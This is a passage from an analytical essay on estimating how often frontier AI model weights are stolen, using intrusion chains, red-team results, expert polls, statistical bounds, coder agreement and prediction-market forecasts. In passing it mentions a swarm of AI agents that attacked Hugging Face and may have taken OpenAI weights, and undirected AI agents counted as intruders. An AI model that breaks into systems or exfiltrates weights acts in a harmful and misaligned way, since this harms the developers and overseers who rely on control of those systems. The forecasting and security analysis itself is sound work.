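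The chain covers only intruders who start with a foothold in the office systems, so other routes need their own terms. If intruders land directly on the research network 0.05 times a year, with the same one-in-ten chance of theft, and staff steal weights 0.005 times a year, the total is 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.005, or 0.03 thefts a year. The annual probability of theft rises from 2% to 3%.

Small disagreements about the probability of each step can change the result a lot. Halving both step probabilities cuts the annual probability of theft to 0.5%, and doubling both raises it to about 7.7%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of reaching a developer's research network is 5% or 20%, so the estimate depends heavily on where those numbers come from.

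### Step probabilities from past intrusions

Verizon's ratio of breaches to incidents, 71%, isn't the chance that an intruder gets data out, because the incidents include denial-of-service attacks, which almost never lead to a breach. The ratio is 34% for finance and 98% for agriculture because finance is one of the main targets of these attacks, not because banks are three times better than farms at stopping intruders who are already inside.

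In the SolarWinds campaign, fewer than 100 of the up to 18,000 customers who downloaded the tainted update were hacked through it, or about 0.6%. Like the 0.3% for all Orion customers, this share is probably far too low for a frontier developer. The 18,000 also includes customers who never installed the update. If only 6,000 of the downloads had given the intruders working access, the share would be 1.7%.

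The 0.6% may also describe the wrong step. It counts customers whose servers communicated with the intruders, so it is closer to the chance that a planted program becomes a usable foothold than to the chance that a foothold leads to the most valuable systems.

SolarWinds' own network is a better example of an intruder moving towards what a company values most, and shows how hard the last step is to record. The intruders reached its software development environment and gathered files that the company believes held source code. They then moved files to another machine, apparently to send them out. Five months into the investigation, with two outside firms helping, SolarWinds still couldn't determine what some of those files contained and hadn't established how the intruders first got in.

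Past cases have a more general bias, because firms are more likely to notice intrusions that get far. Suppose a developer suffers 100 footholds, and ten of them reach the research network. It detects nine of those ten, but only 30 of the 90 that did not. In its records, nine of 39 footholds, or 23%, reached the research network, although the true figure is 10%.

That error does no harm if the developer multiplies the 23% by the 39 footholds it detected, since the result is the nine cases it saw. But if someone corrects the number of footholds to 100 and keeps the 23%, the result is 23 cases instead of ten. The rate can also be too low, because a skilled spy who reaches the weights may leave fewer traces than a clumsy criminal who gets no further than a laptop.

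### Step probabilities from red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, a firm pays testers to attack it. Some exercises, which Verizon calls "assume compromise", begin by giving the testers access to a machine inside the network. These exercises suit the chain well because they all start from a foothold and somebody records the failures.

Testers often stop early because their time runs out or their contract forbids going further. Suppose that in ten exercises, two teams reach the research network, defenders catch three, and five run out of time. Counting every team that didn't reach the network as a failure gives a success rate of 20%. Leaving out the five unfinished exercises gives 40%. If all five would have succeeded with another month, which a state attacker can usually take, the rate is 70%.

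Testers also behave differently from real intruders. Verizon compared the two and found stealing passwords from a computer's memory was one of the most common methods in real incidents, appearing in 20% of them, but was much less prominent in red-team exercises. Verizon suggests the test setup explains the gap. Testers more often went after badly configured service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems.

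The final step is the hardest to test, since few developers would let a contractor leave with a working copy of their best model. A developer could instead create a dummy file of the same size, protect it in the same way and see whether the testers can get it out.

Some firms map who can log in to what and calculate the routes an intruder could take. Verizon reports that in one set of these maps, 16% of organisations had about 80% exposure, meaning that an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrative account or system. That figure describes the worst-protected sixth of organisations, so a forecaster who applied it to all of them would overstate the risk for the rest. The maps also show only which routes exist. An intruder still has to find one and follow it without being caught.

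### Step probabilities from expert judgement

Experts can estimate steps that have no record and take a developer's defences into account. The main weakness of their estimates is that nobody can check them against outcomes. In the SaferAI project on AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues had a single expert review the starting values in each of their nine models. They also found that experts differed widely in how sure they were of their own ranges, and that the language models used in place of experts gave more confident estimates than the humans did.

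Averaging experts' answers for each step before multiplying can introduce another error. One expert might think a developer is well defended and put both steps at 0.01, while another thinks it is badly defended and puts both at 0.19. The average for each step is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.01 chance that a foothold ends in theft. But the first expert's answers imply a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and the second's imply 0.19 × 0.19, or 0.0361. The average of those two chances is about 0.018, nearly twice as high.

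With two footholds a year, the rate of theft is then 0.036 instead of 0.02. The rates differ because experts who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the next. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by running each expert's estimates through the whole model separately and combining only the results.

### Why a state's step probability needs a state's foothold rate

Criminals are behind most break-ins at ordinary companies. Verizon found state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of breaches. An ordinary criminal who gets into an AI developer may look for passwords to sell or files to hold for ransom, and may never look for the research network. A state that wants the weights will keep going, with more skill and patience, so each type of attacker needs a separate chain of conversion rates between stages.

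In this example, states account for 15% of a developer's two footholds a year, and all the step probabilities are invented.

| Intruder | Footholds per year | Chance of reaching the research network | Chance of theft from there | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0017 |
| States | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Total | 2 | | | 0.077 |

The annual probability of theft is about 7%, and nearly all of it comes from states. A forecaster who multiplied both footholds by states' chance of turning a foothold into a theft would get 0.5 thefts a year, or a 39% annual probability. That would assume every ransomware gang is as able and motivated to steal the model as a spy agency. Using the criminals' chance for everyone would give an annual probability of 0.2%.

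The estimate now depends most on the state share, which varies widely between industries. According to Verizon, espionage was a motive in 5% of breaches at professional services firms, 16% in the information sector and 71% at utilities. Motive is only a rough guide to whether a state was involved, since some employees steal secrets for a competitor. But if states were behind 5% of the developer's footholds, the annual probability of theft would be about 3%, and if they were behind 71%, it would be 30%.

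I expect the share to be higher at a frontier developer than in the information sector as a whole, which includes many firms that no spy agency cares about. Spies also hide better than criminals, so any share based on detected intrusions is probably too low. If a criminal breaks in and sells the login to a state, the rest of the intrusion belongs in the state's row.

### What a count of zero allows

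The other way to estimate the rate of theft is to use the record of thefts directly instead of the chain, even if the record contains none. Suppose eight developers go five years without a known theft, which makes 40 firm-years. The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of firm-years, because the chance of seeing no thefts is only 5% when about 3 are expected. Here the bound is 3/40, or 0.075 thefts per firm-year (roughly 7.5% a year), which is half the 0.15 bound for 20 firm-years.

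This assumes that every theft would have become known. If only a quarter would, the 40 firm-years are worth only ten, and the bound rises to 3/10, or about 30% a year. (At rates this high the annual probability is a little lower than the rate, in this case 26%.) In general,

upper bound = 3 / (firm-years × share of thefts that would be known)

The share of thefts that would be known can differ from year to year, because recent thefts have had less time to come to light. If half of all thefts in the first 30 firm-years would be known, but only a tenth of those in the latest 10, the record is equivalent to 15 + 1 = 16 firm-years in which every theft would be known, and the bound is 0.19.

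None of these bounds is a best guess. If the industry has recorded no thefts in 40 firm-years, a developer can't rule out a risk as high as 7.5% a year, but it shouldn't conclude that its risk is that high. Someone who needs a single figure from the record alone can add half an event to the count, a common statistical convention, which here gives 0.5/40, or about 1.3% a year.

Counting footholds as well doesn't tighten the bound. At two footholds per firm-year, the 40 firm-years include 80 footholds, none of which led to theft, so the chance that a foothold ends in theft is at most about 3/80. Multiplying by two footholds a year gives 0.075 again.

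A count of zero is more useful as a check on a chain. The first example, with 0.02 thefts per firm-year, predicts 0.8 thefts in 40 firm-years and a 45% chance of seeing none, so a count of zero is consistent with it. The mistaken estimate of 0.5 predicts 20 thefts. Even if only a quarter of them became known, the expected count would be five, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%.

The result is less clear-cut for the estimate with separate rows for criminals and states, which predicts about three thefts in 40 firm-years. The chance of seeing no known thefts would be only about 5% if every theft became known, but 46% if a quarter did. Whether the record counts against that estimate therefore depends almost entirely on what share of thefts the forecaster thinks have gone unnoticed or unreported.

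## Writing the definition down and checking published probabilities against it

All the choices behind an estimate fit on one page, which lets a reader compare the estimate with somebody else's.

### A one-page template

The template has eight fields. The last column fills them in for an estimate of weight theft at five developers over five years.

| Field | What it has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
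| Stage | How far the intruder must get, with a test an outsider could apply | Weight theft: a copy good enough to run the model reaches a place the developer doesn't control |
| Asset | Which models or information, and how to treat partial copies | Any unreleased or closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations; a partial copy counts if repairing it would cost less than a tenth of the original training |
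| Victims | Which firms, fixed on what date, and whose systems count as theirs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, fixed on January 1, 2027, plus suppliers that hold weights on their behalf |
| Intruders | Who counts and who doesn't | Anyone without permission, including staff and AI agents that nobody directed; not authorised testers, and not customers who leak a copy they were given |
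| Evidence level | Whether the event must only happen, or someone must also detect it, report it, publish it or blame a culprit | It happens, whether or not anyone finds out |
| Unit | What the count is divided by | Firm-years |
| Period | Start, end, and which date places an event | January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2031, by the date the copy left |
| Merging rule | When several intrusions or copies count as one event | Copies that one intruder takes from one developer count once, unless six months pass without known activity; thefts from two developers count as two |

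The estimate itself then takes one line, for example 0.02 thefts per firm-year.

The asset field needs exact numbers. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated…*, a question on a public forecasting site, sorts stolen models by the computing power used to train them. Its first threshold is "10e26" operations by 2026. In standard computer notation that means 10^27, but many people write it when they mean 10^26. The theft of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would count only if the threshold is 10^26.

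If the estimate covers many years, a rule can replace the list of named victims. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection written for forecasting tournaments, calls a lab "leading" if, in the past two years, it has done a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at that time. This rule covers new firms automatically, but it is generous, since a firm whose largest run used 10^25 operations would still qualify if the largest ever used 10^27. The collection leaves some judgement calls to a "resolution council", and a forecaster who expects disputed cases should also write down who will settle them.

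Even a carefully worded question can exclude an event it seems meant to cover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that AI experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster can look for such gaps by inventing a near miss for every field and deciding in advance whether it should count.

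### Having two people code the same incidents

Two people who fill in the template separately for the same incidents should get the same answers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 failures in services that run AI models, describes a workable procedure for this. Two raters labelled about a fifth of the incidents using a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. As a test, the researchers drew 31 incidents at random and relabelled them from the rulebook. The new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time.

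Some agreement happens by luck, especially when there are only two possible answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 40 incidents reached a research network, and each says yes to 20. They both say yes to the same 17, both say no to another 17, and disagree about the remaining six. Observed agreement is 34/40, or 0.85. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and both say no another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.7.

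*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of what influences the response to security incidents, uses a common scale for kappa that runs from "slight" to "almost perfect", with 0.7 rated "substantial". The bands are only the opinion of the two statisticians who proposed them. With 40 incidents, the 95% range around 0.7 is about 0.48 to 0.92, so a test of this size can expose a bad definition but can't prove a definition is good.

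The six disputed cases are more useful to read than the score. If four of them involve source code on an outside host, the stage field needs a rule about source code. The coders should then test the new rule on fresh incidents, since they used the old ones to write it.

### When the event is rare

Kappa can be hard to interpret for events as rare as weight theft. Suppose two coders each mark one theft among 100 incidents, but they pick different incidents. They agree on 98 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9802, so kappa is −0.01. The low score is fair in one sense, because the coders disagree about every theft either of them found. But kappa can also be very low when raters disagree very little. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a medical study, eight raters checked the same 20 sets of records. They agreed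 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.027, because almost all the answers were the same.

One remedy is to put more of the rare cases into the test. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied posts on a social network for AI agents, where only 5.7% of posts made the strong kind of claim under study. A random sample of 100 would have included about six of these, so the researchers drew half the sample from posts that the first coder had already marked as strong claims. There are no confirmed thefts of frontier weights to add, so the forecaster has to write hypothetical cases, such as a theft of two-thirds of the weights, or of an encrypted copy whose key leaks a year later.

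A kappa from an enriched sample applies only to that mix of cases. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies anyway. It helps to also report a simpler number, the share of incidents counted by at least one coder that both coders counted. That share is 17 of 23 in the example with 40 incidents and none of two in the example with two thefts.

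Neither number tests the merging rule if both coders start from a ready-made list of incidents. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, two coders catalogued safeguards from the same literature. One produced 412 records and the other 218, and only 172 matched. The agreement it reports covers only the matched records, not the coders' decisions about what to include or where to split one record into two. For a tally of compromises, both coders should therefore start from the same news reports and company statements, and compare their totals before they compare labels. Given the Fireworks breaches, for example, one coder might list a single campaign and the other five victims.

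### One belief, several headlines

The 0.02 in the example is the rate that the chain from foothold to weight theft gave for outsiders who start in a developer's office systems. Someone who held that belief could publish any of these figures for the five developers:

| What the headline describes | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One named developer loses weights in one year | 1 − exp(−0.02) | 2% |
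| At least one of the five does, in one year | 1 − exp(−0.02 × 5) | 10% |
| At least one of the five does, over five years | 1 − exp(−0.02 × 25) | 39% |
| The same, and the public learns of it in time | 1 − exp(−0.02 × 25 × 0.25) | 12% |
| The same, and officials blame someone in time | 1 − exp(−0.02 × 25 × 0.1) | 5% |

The last two rows use invented figures, assuming that a quarter of thefts become public before the five years end and that officials blame someone for a tenth of them.

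A quarter may not be too pessimistic. Dean reports a January 2025 poll in which ten people at a session on AI security gave a 46.9% chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. The public would usually learn later than the government, if at all.

The 39% also depends on thefts at different developers being independent. If every campaign took weights from all five at once, the probability would fall to 1 − exp(−0.1), or 10%.

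### Stolen or leaked before 2030

Readers can run the same arithmetic backwards on published forecasts. Metaculus has a question, *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, on whether anyone will steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030. In late 2024 the forecast was 65%, based on six forecasters. That is too few to represent wider opinion, and the forecast predates the large gains in AI hacking ability during 2026.

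The wording covers much more than the example. "Leaked" would include a customer posting a copy online, as happened with Mistral's model, and perhaps an accident with no attacker. "Any AI system" includes small and outdated models. The question also uses the phrase "frontier AI lab" without naming any labs, which alone can explain much of the gap between 39% and 65%. A 65% chance over five years is a rate of −ln(0.35)/5, or 0.21 events a year across the industry. That is about 4% a year for each lab if there are five labs, or about 2% if there are ten. A forecaster who believed in the 0.02 rate and had ten labs in mind would answer 63%, even with leaks excluded.

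A forecast can be very low when the event is narrow. An older question on the same site, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022), asked whether a leak or hack would release one language model, Meta's OPT-175B, within about eight months. Its 57 forecasters settled on 1%, and it resolved No. That forecast implies a rate of about 1.5% a year for one model. If 14 models each faced that rate independently for five years, the chance of at least one leak would be 66%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 65 but could come from the same view of how risky it is to hold a valuable model.

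### Announced before 2027

Manifold's market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, which covers announcements before 2027, stood at 41% in May 2026, with 36 traders. It resolves Yes only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses that it suffered a cyberattack after the market opened and believes that someone stole the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. The criteria fill in the victims and evidence fields well but leave some doubt about the intruders, since theft by a lab's own engineer may not count as a "cyberattack".

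The 41% price looks high. It covers four labs for the remaining seven months, or 2.3 firm-years, which implies about 0.23 announced thefts per firm-year. One trader noted that the market had already run for two and a half years, or ten firm-years, without a documented theft. At a rate of 0.23, the chance of that is about 10%. At the 0.02 rate, with a quarter of thefts becoming public, the chance of an announced theft in the seven months would be about 1%. The risk could have risen sharply in 2026, but a lab would still have to notice a theft and choose to announce it before the end of the year.

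Two traders, both apparently bots, made the same point in the comments and estimated the chance at 18% and about 25%. One listed the incidents that came closest, including the outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview and the breach of OpenAI's internal forum, and found that none involved stolen weights.

Manifold's traders use play money, as The Information notes, and this market had little trading even by the site's standards. Its total volume was about 1,800 units of the site's currency, while a popular market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, had 248 traders and a volume of about 62,000 units in June. A single bet of 78 units moved the theft market from 43.3% to 39.6%, so a difference of a few points means little.

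As of early December 2026, none of the four labs appears to have made such an announcement, though a lab could have missed a theft or kept it quiet.

### Blamed on a Russian actor before 2030

The most carefully worded of these questions, Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*, is about whether anyone will publicly blame such an actor for taking a large frontier developer's weights before 2030. It stood at 50% in December 2025, but with only three traders and 107 units traded, that figure may be little more than the market's starting probability.

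Its rules are still worth borrowing. The victim must have trained the stolen model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The thief must have a Russian connection and be described as sophisticated. An insider counts only if they acted for Russian interests and not purely for personal gain. Attribution can come from a listed government, from the victim or a major security firm with support from a leading news outlet, or from an unusually well-sourced press investigation. A denial by the victim weighs heavily against a Yes. The market needs no merging rule, since one qualifying theft is enough for a Yes.

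Two coders could still disagree about a partly trained model because two clauses set different conditions for counting it. Under one, the model counts only if its training was at least 70% complete. Under the other, it counts if training was 70% complete "or frontier capabilities" were present. A model that was half trained and already among the best in the world would count only under the second clause.

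The 50% is also hard to believe as an estimate. Over four years, it implies 0.17 thefts a year that are publicly blamed on Russian actors. If a tenth of their thefts are publicly blamed on them, Russian actors alone would be stealing weights 1.7 times a year. Nearly every event that satisfies this market would also satisfy the Metaculus question on stolen or leaked weights. Accepting both 50% for this market and 65% for the Metaculus question therefore means believing that, if any weights are stolen or leaked, there is about a three-quarters chance of a Russian theft that somebody detects, publicizes and attributes.

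### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* (2026) asks whether anyone will confirm by the end of 2026 that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face also took OpenAI model weights. The forecast probability was 7% in September 2026, with 14 forecasters.

The 7% applies to a single incident that has already happened, so it can't be converted into a rate per firm-year. It combines the chance that the agents took weights with the chance that, if they did, someone confirms it by the end of December. A forecaster who gave even odds of confirmation would have to put the chance of theft at 14%. One who thought OpenAI's investigators would almost certainly find and disclose a theft would put it close to 7%. A full definition would also have to name who can confirm the theft. The probability should fall as the deadline approaches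 without confirmation, even if nobody learns anything new about what the agents did.

### The AI 2027 workshop poll

Dean's security supplement to the AI 2027 scenario includes a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley on November 16, 2024. Of the 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier model weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

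The resulting 78% is the share of people who agreed, not a probability of theft. People who put the chance of theft at 55% or at 99% could all agree. If agreeing means at least 50%, neutral means 50% and disagreeing means at most 50%, the group's average probability could be anywhere from 46% to 89%. Dean accurately describes the result as a strong consensus, but the consensus is only that theft is more likely than not. The respondents had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they probably worried about theft more than most experts do.

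People can easily confuse a share with a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of panelists would later say that a given scenario best matched the state of AI. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, then changed the wording after readers objected.

Small changes in a question's wording can also affect estimates far more than its definition does. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which different wording changed the estimated risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Anyone who polls experts about theft should publish the exact question along with the template.

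The AI 2027 statement requires a state to be the thief, unlike the Metaculus question, but it doesn't require anyone to find out. None of the five figures describes quite the same event as any other:

| Forecast | Figure | Date | Respondents | Whose weights | Who takes them | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, stolen or leaked before 2030 | 65% | Late 2024 | 6 | Any frontier lab's | Anyone | Unstated in the question |
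| Manifold, announced before 2027 | 41% | May 2026 | 36 | Four named labs' | Any cyberattacker | The lab's own disclosure |
| Manifold, Russian theft before 2030 | 50% | December 2025 | 3 | Large frontier developers' | A sophisticated Russian actor | Public attribution |
| Metaculus, Hugging Face incident | 7% | September 2026 | 14 | OpenAI's | The AI agents in that incident | Confirmation before 2027 |
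| Dean, workshop poll | 78% agreed | November 2024 | 27 | Any US company's frontier model | A state | None |

Averaging the figures in the column would be meaningless. A forecaster who wants to use one should first restate it in the terms of their own template, then give it very little weight if only a handful of people produced it.

### Whether fine definitions leave anything to count

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the template is useless in practice. Each field excludes some incidents, and a definition that specifies the models, firms, intruders and evidence would leave only one incident or none, too few to estimate much from. The sceptic would prefer one broad definition that covers enough incidents to estimate a rate.

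A broad definition hides this problem without solving it. Estimating the rate of weight theft from a dozen break-ins into email and personnel software requires an assumption about how often such break-ins lead to weight theft, and a single broad number doesn't show that assumption.

Forecasters don't have to choose one definition. They can record every incident in full and then report several counts side by side, each contained in the one above it. In this invented record, five developers have been watched for four years, or 20 firm-years:

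| Count | Events | Rate per firm-year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any compromise, including by staff or through suppliers | 12 | 0.6 | 0.31 to 1.05 |
| Research-network access, loss of secrets or weight theft | 3 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| Weight theft | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.15 |

The top row has to include staff and suppliers. Otherwise, a theft by an engineer would appear in the bottom row but not the top.

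Recording the details first makes this possible, because anyone can combine fine categories later, while splitting a coarse one means going back to the sources for every incident. A reader who thinks suppliers shouldn't count can remove them and recalculate. A security team can watch the top row for changes that would take decades to appear in the bottom row.

However, nested counts don't tighten the upper limit on weight theft, and estimating a rate of theft from three serious intrusions still depends on judgement. The counts also don't correct for intrusions that nobody noticed, which may be missing from all three rows in different proportions.

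The top row can also be a poor guide to the bottom one. If cheap AI agents let criminals break into twice as many office accounts, the top row's count could double while the risk from a patient state stayed the same. The count could also fall while the risk from a state rose, if developers secured their office software but a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer.

A table with three rates also lets people quote whichever they prefer. A company selling security tools could correctly cite 0.6 per firm-year, and a developer could correctly cite zero. Forecasters can limit this by stating which row fits their question before they count incidents, and by putting that row's definition in the same sentence as its number.
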